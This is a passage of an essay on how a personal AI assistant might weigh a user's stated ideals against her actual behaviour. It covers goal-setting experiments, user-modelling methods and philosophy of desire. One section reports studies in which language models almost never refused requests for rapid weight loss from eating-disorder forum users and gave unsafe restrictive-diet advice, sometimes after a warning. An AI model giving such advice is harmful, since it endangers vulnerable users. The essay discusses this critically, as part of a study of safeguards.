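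A statement may also be useful for one purpose and useless for another. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) recommends judging a stated preference by its intended use. The paper compared what people said they valued in AI replies with how they rated actual replies. Their general priorities fitted the qualities they perceived in the replies, but on average had almost no relation to the measurable text features meant to represent those qualities. Specific requests about length were a better guide to how much length affected their ratings. If Ana says she wants to be a writer, that may show what she admires without helping anyone predict what she will do on Tuesday. Her 30-minute limit on video is much easier to act on.

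People pursue some goals mainly to please others or avoid guilt, and these goals belong more to the ought self than to the ideal self. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports an experiment on career goals that used a psychological measure of this, called self-concordance. People rate four reasons for pursuing a goal. Enjoying it and finding it valuable raise the score, while guilt and outside pressure lower it. Scores run from −8 to +8, and the average among 323 employed adults was only 1.9, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the scores were normally distributed, about one person in five would have scored below zero, meaning that guilt and pressure outweighed enjoyment and value. Ana might score high on writing fiction and low on becoming a lawyer, even if she stated both goals with equal conviction.

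Goals can also conflict. Ana wants to write every morning and to answer her colleagues before nine, and on a busy day she can't do both. If she spends the morning on email, an assistant that had recorded only the writing goal would count this as a lapse, even though she met her other goal.

Finally, an ideal may be romantic, as when Ana pictures having written a novel more vividly than writing it. In the earlier example, she expected 8 units of satisfaction for 6 units of effort. Suppose she has no present bias but the real satisfaction is only 5. She would plan to write, try it for a morning or two, find that it wasn't worth the effort, and stop. Her log would again show two mornings of writing in a fortnight, but they would probably come at the start. An assistant might learn more by asking her how those two mornings had gone than by asking her to restate the goal.

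### Goals that an AI helped to write

An assistant could help people with vague goals write better ones. Schimpf and colleagues randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and the US to one of three ways of setting career goals for the next month. One group typed in their goals without help. Another first answered written questions about their work, what energised them and what mattered to them, including whether each goal was something they wanted to do or felt they should do. The third group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach running on Claude Sonnet, which covered similar topics and helped them work out their goals.

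About two weeks later, participants rated their progress from 1 to 7. A language model rated how specific each goal was from 0 to 4, based on whether it had a time frame and a measurable result. It also sorted the goals into career goals and others. The analysis covers the 323 people who came back and passed the attention checks.

| Group | People | Progress (1–7) | Specificity (0–4) | Goals not about careers |
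|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 105 | 3.02 | 0.75 | 13% |
| Questionnaire | 111 | 3.34 | 0.85 | 11% |
| Chatbot | 107 | 3.45 | 2.04 | 40% |

The chatbot group made significantly more progress than the unaided group, but the difference between the chatbot and the questionnaire could easily be due to chance. The comparison with the questionnaire is also slightly unfair. The app required at least 20 minutes, and 53 people gave up, so those who remained may have been unusually persistent.

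The chatbot didn't raise self-concordance, which was about the same in all three groups, but it made people feel more accountable to the goal-setting system. People who felt more accountable reported more progress. If Ana writes more because she expects her assistant to ask about it, the extra mornings in her log are only weak evidence that she wants to write, because her mother might get her to fill in law school applications in the same way.

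The last column of the table suggests that people's stated goals depend heavily on how they are asked. Schimpf and colleagues asked everyone for career goals, and nearly everyone who typed in their goals without a conversation gave career goals. But Leon had instructions to follow whatever the user considered most important, and 40% of the goals in that group weren't about careers. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and Leon's instructions partly explain the result. Still, many people in the other groups may have had more important goals that they left out because the question was about careers.

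In that experiment, people still chose their own goals. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, had an AI write some participants' goals. They recruited 470 American adults who hadn't made any New Year's resolutions and asked each to write at least 100 words about the past year. One group then wrote three goals of their own. In the other group, each person retyped, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written based on their account of the year.

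The AI's goals scored higher on SMART, a common checklist that asks whether a goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. They got 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the goals people had written themselves. Another AI model did the scoring, but human raters found a similar difference in a sample of 90 goals. However, people with AI-written goals rated them only 4.9 on a seven-point scale for reflecting "what I truly want", while people who had written their own rated theirs 6.3. The gap was even bigger for how much people felt the goals were their own, at 4.2 against 6.2. This second gap was largest among people with little confidence in their own abilities, who Chi and colleagues think are the most likely to ask an AI for help.

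Two weeks later, 332 people returned. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. The people with AI-written goals also remembered them less accurately.

Chi and colleagues conclude that a well-formed goal does little for people who don't feel it is theirs. But GPT-5.2 chose the goals as well as the words, so we can't determine from the experiment how much of the difference came from the wording. GPT-5.2 inferred what people wanted next from a description of their past year, and may have got some of it wrong. Participants couldn't correct these mistakes, although most real products would let them. Those who wrote their own goals could also have picked things they were about to do anyway.

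Whatever the explanation, the experiment shows that the goal an assistant has on record may not be the user's own. Suppose Ana had said only that she wanted to write more, the assistant had turned this into "write 500 words of fiction before 8 a.m. every day until March", and she had agreed after a glance. The assistant would then count a morning with 300 words as a failure, even though it had chosen the target itself. It would have created part of the gap between her ideal and her behaviour, and over time its suggestions might also change what she wants.

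Chi and colleagues recommend that people write the first draft of a goal themselves and that the AI only suggest improvements. They also suggest asking "Does this feel like your goal?" before the person starts on it. An assistant could keep Ana's original words next to the revised version and mark which details it had added. If she later ignored the 500-word target but still wrote most mornings, it would be clear that she was still pursuing her own goal and had dropped only the target the assistant added.

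### Ideals that would harm the person

A goal can be clear, sincere and entirely the person's own, and still be one an assistant shouldn't help with. Someone with anorexia may name a target weight and a date, which would meet many of the SMART criteria.

Psychiatrists describe anorexia as "ego-syntonic", meaning its symptoms fit the person's idea of who they are. *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* gives the example of someone who values discipline and sees a very low weight as proof of it. The paper quotes a description of low weight and restrictive eating as "accomplishments of the 'best self'". In such cases, there may be no gap between what the person says and does. Ana says one thing and does another, which at least gives her assistant a sign that something needs explaining. An assistant that looked only for gaps like hers would treat a user who planned to eat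 very little, and did so, as doing well.

The person may still be in conflict with themselves. According to *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, an extreme diet can suit a patient's striving for perfection while damaging relationships, spiritual life or a career that the patient also values. In *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, clinicians at Amsterdam UMC report that patients with severe anorexia struggle with the difference between what they want for themselves and what they want when they are very ill.

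Some scholars go further and argue that the high value these patients place on being thin is a "pathological value", which belongs to the illness and not to the person, partly because it tends to fade when the disorder does. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* reviews this argument and points to a difficulty with patients whose identity has changed permanently, so that the disorder has become part of who they are. The argument also seems to apply only to people with a diagnosed mental disorder, so it gives an assistant no grounds for dismissing Ana's wish to write fiction just because the assistant thinks she would be better off asleep.

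AI models often fail to detect a harmful goal when the user presents it as an ordinary one. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, put 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum to three open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a typical question, the user says she is close to her "UGW", forum slang for ultimate goal weight, and asks how to lose weight quickly. The models almost never refused. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models were given only the question as when they were also given a short profile of the user. Profiles that mentioned an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100.

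But many people with an eating disorder won't mention it, because they think of it as self-improvement. The models also relied on a stereotype. Their replies to the same questions scored about 15 to 25 points lower when the profile gave a high body mass index than when it gave a low one. Another AI model scored the replies, and a clinician checked some of them. When the two disagreed, the scoring model had usually rated the reply as safer.

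*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in three small models from 2024. When users who hadn't mentioned an eating disorder asked for a very restrictive diet, a clinician judged about 71% of the sampled replies from each model unsafe. Some replies to other prompts began with a warning and then gave the advice anyway. Newer and larger models may do better, but a warning followed by the same advice would still be a poor safeguard.

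Refusing to discuss food at all would also do harm. Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, interviewed 15 experts on eating disorders and reviewed earlier research. They note that when social media platforms removed too many posts about eating disorders, people in recovery lost a source of support. *Private Yet Social* (2024) describes a ten-day study in which 26 people with eating disorders used a chatbot designed for recovery and felt empowered by it. But Winecoff and Klyman point out that the chatbot sometimes drew attention to weight or supported dieting, and that the participants trusted it highly.

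A personal assistant with months of records has more evidence than the models in these tests. It might notice that a user keeps cancelling dinner with friends as her diet gets stricter, although she has often said how much those friends mean to her. That would be a good reason not to treat her target weight as just another goal, though it wouldn't justify a diagnosis.

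## Building a model of the person from words and conduct

Ana's assistant has one statement from an evening and a log of fourteen mornings, and either could mislead it. Averaging them would describe someone who writes four mornings a week, which matches neither. Researchers have proposed better ways to build a user model, the assistant's stored picture of a person. Some methods combine words and behaviour into one estimate of the person's goal, while others model who the person is separately from who they want to be.

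### One estimate from both kinds of evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to merge them. The assistant lists the goals Ana might have. For each one it estimates how likely the goal was to begin with, how likely she would be to say what she said if she had it, and how likely she would be to act as she did. Then it multiplies:

P(goal | words, behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | goal) × P(behaviour | goal, bias)

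The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the assistant scales the products to add up to 1. The last factor includes a bias because predicting behaviour from a goal also requires an assumption about how well the person acts on that goal.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a formula of this kind on a simple computer game in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023). A human player wants one of four gems in a maze and can ask a robot for help, such as unlocking the blue door. Someone who could walk straight to the green gem wouldn't ask for that, so the request makes the green gem less likely. The program used GPT-3 to estimate the probability of the words and a route planner to estimate the probability of each move. Before anyone had moved, it gave the right gem an average probability of 0.64 with the request and 0.25, which is chance, without it.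 By the end the figures were 0.99 and 0.98, so the request mainly helped early on. People who watched the same games made very similar guesses.

But nobody in the maze asks for a blue key and then does something else. The program assumes that players choose efficient moves apart from some random noise, and Ying and colleagues noticed that a player who stood still for a few turns could mislead it. An assistant's conclusion about Ana would depend on the bias it assumes, even with the same evidence. If it made the program's assumption, it would find twelve missed mornings very hard to reconcile with a wish to write. The formula would also count her behaviour fourteen times, once for each morning, and her statement only once, so the log would outweigh what she said. If the assistant assumed a strong present bias instead, missing most mornings would be about as likely for someone who wants to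 write as for someone who doesn't, so her statement would decide the matter.

The three lunches that Evans and colleagues gave their program show the same thing. Without hyperbolic discounting, the program stopped leaning towards the Vegetarian Cafe and inferred that the walker preferred donuts. It could explain the one long detour only as noise, which made its predictions of later choices vaguer. Even the cautious 0.59 depended on an assumption about noise, and it rose when the researchers assumed from the start that very random behaviour was less likely.

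In one simulation in *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person can see only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because the larger one is out of view. A program that assumes this person is nearly rational infers that the two rewards must be worth about the same. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the program's inferences far more than irrationality of a known type did. Better assumptions do help, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) found in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They modelled people as planning only part of the way, acting, and then planning again, and their program could recognise a goal even from a failed attempt.

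No model of someone's biases will be perfect, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the goals inferred with it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) offers one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is a theorem for settings where actions vary continuously, as in steering. Whatever behaviour the program has observed, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from its assumptions, but whose real goals are more than 70% of the greatest possible distance from the inferred ones. The proof works by adding quirks at exactly the actions in the observed data, and real people's quirks are unlikely to follow that pattern.

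The expected error in the inferred goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, provided that people respond to rewards in a fairly orderly way. Roughly, if an action loses its appeal as something becomes more valuable to a person, it mustn't regain that appeal as the value rises further. Hong and colleagues found simple exceptions to this condition, but small errors in the human model didn't lead to large errors about goals in their simulations or in data from people playing a moon-landing game. This is encouraging only if someone has already supplied a roughly correct account of the person's biases, which nobody can infer from behaviour alone.

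Interpreting a person's words also requires an assumption about why they say them. The maze program is built on the assumption that a speaker mentions useful steps in the best plan, and a player has no reason to ask for a key just to seem like a better person. Ana, however, might have a reason to talk up her writing. If the assistant took her statement as perfectly sincere, it would be making the same kind of mistake about her words that it could make about her behaviour in the mornings.

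### Predicting ideal preferences separately

Joint inference treats what Ana says and does as clues to one underlying goal. But she may really feel drawn to the videos and really wish she didn't, so there would be two preferences to estimate. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that estimates both for news articles.

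The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about articles. For each article, people said how likely they would be to read it now and how likely they would be to save it for later. They also rated how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used these answers to train random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest used only a person's read-now and save-for-later answers about 42 of the articles to predict that person's ratings of the other ten. Some forests predicted the "actual" ratings and others predicted the "ideal" ones.

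The predictions were moderately good. The article that a forest ranked first was among the person's real top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick from ten. For people whose two top articles differed, switching from the "actual" pick to the "ideal" one lowered the actual rating by about 4 points out of 100 and raised the ideal rating by about 15.

Personalisation helped less with ideals, however. Compared with giving everybody the most popular article, it added 6.6 points to the actual ratings but only 3.2 to the ideal ones. Perhaps people's ideals are more alike than their temptations. If so, the forests partly learned a common notion of worthwhile reading, which may differ slightly from any one reader's ideals.

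In the main study, 6,488 new people gave read-now and save-for-later answers for the 42 posts. Nobody asked them about their ideals. Each person then got one recommendation from the remaining ten articles: the one the system predicted they would actually want most, the one it predicted they would ideally want most, or one chosen at random. They could accept it or opt for a random article instead, but everyone then had to read the recommended article. Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than the random one on every measure.

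To compare the two kinds with each other, the researchers looked at the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendations differed:

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful (1–7) | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
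| Felt the company had their interests at heart (1–7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The system that aimed at people's ideals tended to offer personal finance tips where the other offered a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the finance tips less but were more glad to have read them.

This is the most direct evidence that an assistant can estimate an ideal preference and that people appreciate it when one does, but it is evidence about one short article. People rated the article straight after reading it, and nobody followed up to see whether their finances improved. The researchers picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them were far apart, so the gap in an ordinary news feed may be smaller. Even the higher score for feeling better off, 3.91, is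 just below the middle of the scale. And someone who has just read an article she thinks she should read may call the time well spent for that reason alone.

The requirement to read the article also matters, because most people offered the "ideal" article outside the study would have skipped it. Khambatta and colleagues found no sign that the benefits depended on having chosen to read it, but a recommended article can't benefit people who don't open it.

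*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a system can't infer second-order preferences from behavioural data and will have to ask people about them. The experiment is consistent with this argument. The forests could estimate a stranger's ideals only because 898 other people had answered questions about theirs, and even the strangers had rated what they would read rather than provided records of what they had read. If Ana's assistant worked this way, it would guess her ideals from those of people who gave similar answers. The guess could be wrong, and the assistant could easily ask her instead.

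A system of this kind also doesn't settle what the assistant should do. It might predict that Ana would most enjoy a cooking clip and would ideally watch a lecture on plot, but it has no way to weigh enjoyment against feeling better off. It couldn't evaluate writing instead of watching either, unless someone had collected ratings of that too.

### Choices made for later

The save-for-later answers provide evidence that a log of mornings leaves out. Present bias affects such choices much less, which may be why people in the film experiment by Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman picked more serious films for later days. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) found a similar pattern among customers of an online DVD rental company, who kept documentaries longer than action films before returning them.

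An assistant could easily collect this evidence by recording when Ana made each choice and when it was due to take effect. If she asks on Sunday evening for the manuscript to be open at seven on Monday, that request counts as behaviour, and it agrees with what she says. The assistant could also invite such choices by asking her each night what she wants to see first in the morning. Her answers would help distinguish her from the person in the earlier example who gets only 5 units of satisfaction from writing and never plans to do it.

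A choice someone makes for later isn't necessarily truer than one they make for now. Saving a documentary takes little effort, and some people do it to feel like the sort of person who watches documentaries. People may also misjudge what they will enjoy. If Ana's picture of writing is too romantic, she will choose it every Sunday and be wrong each time. It's also unclear how much the save-for-later answers contributed to the forests' predictions, because Khambatta and colleagues always used them together with the read-now answers.

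### A model of the present self and a model of the ideal one

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the philosopher Benjamin Lang proposes an AI advisor that would represent the whole of a person's stated ideal self. The advisor would collect testimony from questionnaires and interviews, along with data such as search history, purchases and fitness tracker readings. Lang wants both because the data can be interpreted in many ways, and testimony is less reliable when people deceive the system or don't know themselves well.

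From this material the advisor would build a "digital duplicate" of the user as they are now and a model of their aspirational self. When the user asks for advice, the advisor would compare the two and give the answer it expects to narrow the gap most. In Lang's example, a guest asks whether to eat the meat dish a generous host has offered. If the guest aspires to be a strict vegetarian, the advisor would presumably suggest declining politely. The answer is less obvious if the guest aspires to think more carefully about what they consume.

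In this design the advisor never has to choose between the two selves, because it always advises moving from the actual self towards the ideal one. One worry is that it might recommend any means of getting there. Lang answers this by making limits on the means part of the ideal. A person may want to lose 20 pounds, but not within a month by any available method. Ana's aspirational model might include writing every morning, sleeping seven hours and not being scolded by a machine. An assistant that got her to write by waking her at five, after too little sleep, would move her away from that ideal.

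Both models have to be open to revision because people's values change. This leads to the Anchoring Problem, since the advisor must decide which of the user's revisions to accept.

The two models would need different kinds of evidence, and the duplicate is harder to build than it looks. Ana's log is a good basis for predicting what she will do at 7 a.m., but Lang also wants the duplicate to capture her present values, so the assistant must again separate her goals from her biases. The aspirational model depends mostly on what she says, so it will include whatever is vague or romantic in her account. Lang also doesn't define a measure of the gap. Going from two mornings to four would narrow it by one measure, but if Ana came to dread the mornings, she might be further than before from the writer she had in mind. The design is a philosophical proposal that nobody has yet tested on users.

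A model of a person built from their words and conduct would be hard to test properly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the field lacks realistic benchmarks for long-term personalisation, and that the preferences being modelled may be changing.

### Models that people can read and edit

Any of these methods can produce a wrong picture of Ana, and she is best placed to notice. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) observes that people often sense that a platform has built a profile of them without knowing what it contains. A language model could show them the profile and point out where it treats temporary behaviour as a lasting preference.

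This is easier when the user model consists of sentences. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that watches what someone does on a computer and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets a score of 1.0, while the guess that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4. Ana's assistant could store both "wants to write every morning" and "usually watches videos at 7 a.m." with high confidence, because a statement about a wish doesn't contradict one about a habit.

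*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model look for observations that are in tension or that recur, then suggest a motive that might explain them. The model repeats the process on its own conclusions to reach broader ones. It might conclude, for example, that a student's many commitments keep her from the learning she says she wants. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated these explanations much deeper than the earlier system's statements (1.17 against −0.37). The researchers conclude that the depth doesn't come at the expense of accuracy, although the average accuracy rating was somewhat lower (1.30 against 1.72). An explanation like this would be more useful to Ana than two separate facts, but it would also be more of a guess.

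Tempo, a program described in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), lets the user correct such guesses. Each person first answers twelve questions about matters such as their roles, routines and sources of stress. Tempo then takes screenshots and sorts what it finds into four levels, from single clicks and scrolls, through actions and recurring activities, up to "strivings", the pursuits a person keeps returning to. When one of the researchers tried it, Tempo suggested that classical music videos, food deliveries, family messages and election news were all ways of coping with homesickness.

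The user can rewrite any of this, and Tempo treats the correction as a constraint when it next revises the model. Fourteen people used it for a week and rated the accuracy of its strivings at an average of 1.25 on a scale from −3 to 3. Adding what users said about themselves improved the individual strivings. Sapkota and colleagues accept that a week is too short to show whether a striving is stable.

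Editing lets what a user says override what their behaviour suggests, which is right when Ana explains that she watches clips because the flat is too quiet. But if she edits her profile in a hopeful moment to say "I am a novelist", Tempo's method would treat her behaviour over the following weeks as a novelist's. In the formula, the edit sets the prior close to certainty, so it would take a great many mornings of evidence to shift it. An assistant could guard against this by dating each correction and asking about it again after a few weeks.

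### What happens when people check their own profiles

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people can correct a profile, using 20 employees of one large organisation. The program, ASPECT, read 90 days of each person's meeting transcripts and work chats, collected examples of 23 traits such as humour and conciseness, and used them to score 92 statements about how the person communicates. The employees scored themselves on the same statements, then compared the two sets of scores while looking at the evidence.

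The program's scores matched people's own ratings exactly in 24% of cases and differed by 1.39 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. When people reviewed the traits, they agreed with the program in 141 of 411 cases and kept their own score instead in 142. They changed their rating in about 18% of reviews, either adopting the program's score or choosing one in between. The exact share is uncertain because the paper reports 42 compromises in one place and 99 in another. One person who claimed not to make others laugh conceded the point after seeing several examples of doing so.

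Shang and colleagues noticed that some of the disagreements arose because participants rated themselves by who they wished to be, while ASPECT had evidence only of how they came across at work. One participant preferred to appear less sentimental and worried than the messages suggested. Another agreed that the messages were well structured but said this was an effort to look professional and "not really who I am". So an assistant can't always tell whether a self-description is a fact or a hope. If Ana says "I'm a morning person", the assistant should find out which she means before recording it.

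ASPECT also made many mistakes. It had no record of small talk from before a meeting's recording started. It mistook a project manager's professional talk about risks for personal anxiety, missed sarcasm, and attributed other people's remarks to one host. When it found no examples of a trait, it gave a low score. That worked quite well for angry outbursts, but an assistant that did the same for Ana would wrongly record that she hadn't written on the mornings she used her paper notebook.

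The researchers then had a language model answer imaginary workplace messages on each person's behalf. People ranked the replies written from ASPECT's profile first 42.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for generic replies and 25% for replies written from their own self-ratings. This doesn't show that behaviour is a better guide in general, because the ASPECT replies also drew on real examples of the person's messages, which the others lacked, and the aim was to sound like the person as they are. That is the right aim for drafting Ana's emails, but someone who wanted help to become less blunt would need a different one. Preferences also varied a good deal, and a few people clearly preferred the replies based on their self-ratings.

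Seeing the evidence seems to have helped people correct both the program's mistakes and their own. But the study had no independent measure of how they communicate, so it can't show how often they ended up closer to the truth. Some may have deferred to the program because it sounded confident and listed quotations.

### Asking about a missed goal

An assistant can also update its model by asking Ana what happened. A group led from Delft University of Technology calls these exchanges "alignment dialogues". Their proposed user model links a person's actions to the values those actions promote or harm, and records how the situation changes those links. If a user is cutting down on sugar but orders sweets for her birthday, the assistant should add an exception for birthdays to its model and keep the goal.

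*Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for a chatbot to ask people about situations in which they might not stick to a health goal. Each of 234 people described a goal and three such situations, and the chatbot picked one situation to discuss. It asked one group broad open questions, such as what had influenced the choice, why that mattered and how it felt. It asked another group specific open questions about the social setting, the circumstances and the person's values. The third group answered those specific questions by choosing from lists. The chatbot then summarised the information it had gathered, and people rated the summary and the conversation.

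The lists gave a less complete picture, at 3.78 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for the specific open questions and 4.12 for the broad ones. The broad questions made for a slightly worse conversation than the specific ones and left people feeling less proud of themselves. Chen and colleagues suspect that repeated "why" questions sound like a demand for justification. Later broad questions also drew out less new information, with 83% of answers to the first containing something new but only 27% of answers to the fourth. The style of question made no clear difference to shame or guilt, which depended mainly on how prone to shame the person already was.

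People with a university degree preferred the specific open questions to the broad ones, while those who had only finished high school liked the specific open questions least. Chen and colleagues suggest offering a few options first and then inviting people to add anything in their own words. Ana's assistant might ask whether she had slept badly, had work on her mind or just didn't feel like writing, and let her give a different answer.

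These results come from situations that people expected to face, and talking calmly about a workout one might skip is easier than explaining at 7 a.m. why one is skipping it. The participants also judged only the summary, so it isn't known whether an assistant using the updated model would have helped them more later. Exceptions could also cause problems as they accumulate. Bad sleep, a deadline and a visit from her sister might each be a good reason for Ana to miss a morning, but if her assistant accepted twelve such reasons in a fortnight, its model would still record that she wants to write every morning but no longer predict that she will.

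## Whether the ideal self has authority over the acting self

An assistant with an accurate model of Ana would know that she wants to write every morning and will probably watch videos instead, but it couldn't learn from the model which of these should count for more at 7 a.m. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain why being more considered or more truly hers would give Ana's ideal authority over her conduct, though most people first favour the ideal for those reasons. Economists have had a similar argument about whether people have consistent preferences underneath their mistakes.

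### Desires about desires

The best-known attempt is Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; also in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as watch videos, a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He is mainly interested in second-order volitions, which are second-order desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

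Frankfurt explains the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand them. The doctor has no wish to take the drug, and might even arrange things so that he can't. When Ana says she wants to want to write, she may, like the doctor, only want to feel the urge that novelists describe. An assistant that cleared her mornings would then have misunderstood her. If she instead wants the desire to write to get her to her desk, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt points out that she must then already have some desire to write, since she can't want a desire to move her if she doesn't have it.

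Frankfurt describes three addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. The "wanton" addict has conflicting desires too, but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Three people with these attitudes could each watch 95 minutes of short video a day and leave identical logs. Only the unwilling viewer could sensibly complain that her assistant was helping her act on a desire she had rejected.

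According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to stop and so makes it "more truly his own". If Ana has done the same with her desire to write, the assistant has a reason to treat it differently from her desire for videos. But Frankfurt was explaining free will, and his account allows second-order volitions to be unwise. He says a person may form one capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. Ana might have formed hers just after watching a film about a novelist. People can also have conflicting second-order desires, which may leave them unsure which first-order desire they should act on.

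In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson asks why a desire should matter more because it is about another desire. Adding a second-order desire to Ana's conflict gives her three desires instead of two. She might be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his first-order desires. A third-order desire could support it, but the same question would then arise about the third-order desire.

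Frankfurt anticipated this problem and answered that when someone commits decisively to a desire, no further question remains at any higher level. Watson finds this arbitrary. He argues that if the commitment gives the desire its special status, the levels don't explain that status, and that people mostly commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. That seems true of Ana. On that first evening she was probably thinking about how to spend her mornings, and she is unlikely to have surveyed her desires and picked one to support.

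In his introduction to the later collection, Watson adds that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work perfectly, and he concedes that his own theory has the same problem. This problem is practical for an assistant that talks to someone every day, because an ideal it had gradually talked Ana into could pass Frankfurt's test.

### Values and cool moments

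Watson instead distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. Ana values writing if she judges it worth doing. Her values are the aims and principles she would say, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make for a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

People sometimes desire things they see no value in. Watson's example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. More often, people see some value in what they desire but desire it more strongly than that value warrants. Ana's desire for videos seems to be of the second kind, since her ideal allows her up to 30 minutes a day.

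Watson also notices that a desire can temporarily change what a person says is worthwhile. At 7 a.m. Ana may say, and believe, that rest matters more than a chapter. If she thought otherwise the evening before and thinks otherwise again by noon, Watson would suspect that the desire caused her judgment. But she might also think, at calm times, that silly clips are a good way to spend half an hour when she is tired. Watson says that we can similarly value eating when hungry, even at times when we aren't hungry. An assistant could try to tell the two cases apart by asking her in the evening, as well as in the morning, what she thinks of watching clips.

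A calm statement doesn't always express a value either. Watson describes someone who learned as a child that divorce is wicked, and who still recoils from it although he sees no reason to stay married. People express such attitudes in the language of values and feel guilty because of them, but Watson counts them as no more rational than a craving. If Ana's goal is really an obligation she picked up from her writing group, it could be an attitude of this kind, and the assistant would then have less reason to act on it than her guilt suggests.

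Behaviour has a small part in this account. Watson says that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act in suitable circumstances, we should doubt that they held it. Two mornings of writing are enough to pass this test, and the twelve missed mornings don't count as failures, because a person can feel inclined to do something and not do it. An assistant that followed Watson could infer from the log that Ana's value inclined her to write at least sometimes, but it couldn't infer from the ratio of two to twelve how much she valued writing.

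Of the two accounts, Watson's gives an assistant a better reason to give weight to the ideal, because a judgement that something is worth doing comes with reasons that Ana can state and reconsider. It also makes the ideal less orderly, since Watson admits that the idea of most people having articulate, coherent plans for their lives is "something of a fiction" and allows for conflicts that a person can't resolve.

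### When conduct is better than the ideal

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he has the chance, he can't do it, and he decides he must be weak and wicked. By the usual definition this is akrasia, acting against one's considered judgement, but his conduct is far better than his principles. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder called such cases "inverse akrasia".

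Arpaly took the argument beyond morality in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000). In one of her examples, Emily has always believed she should get a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme she becomes restless and sad, for reasons that count against her being there, although she doesn't recognise them as reasons. One day she quits on impulse. She calls herself lazy and irrational, but she is also relieved. Arpaly thinks Emily may be acting more rationally than if she had stayed, because her feelings were responding to facts she had left out of her judgement.

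Ana could be like Emily. Suppose her sister, who has been having a hard year, sends her most of the clips, and the two of them message about them until eight. Ana has never thought of this as something she values, and on that first evening she described it as wasting time on her phone. She would then be responding to a good reason that her stated ideal left out, and an assistant that enforced the ideal would stop these conversations with her sister.

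Arpaly's examples show that considered judgement can be wrong, but not how often. They also depend on the person having good reasons, which the reader is told but an assistant would have to discover. If Ana watches strangers' cooking clips because the next one starts by itself, she has nothing comparable to Huck's sympathy for Jim. Guilt doesn't distinguish the two cases, because Huck feels guilty even though he is acting well. So the assistant can't infer from Arpaly that Ana's behaviour is wiser than her ideal, but it does have a reason to find out what she does in the mornings, and why, before it helps her give them up.

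### The advice of a better-informed self

Another way to defend an ideal is to appeal to what a better-informed and more rational version of the person would want. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines an ordinary person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about means. Railton says that what is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

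Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Railton asks what A+ wants *for A* because the two have different needs. A+ already knows everything, for instance, so he has no use for more information, but he might well want A to have some.

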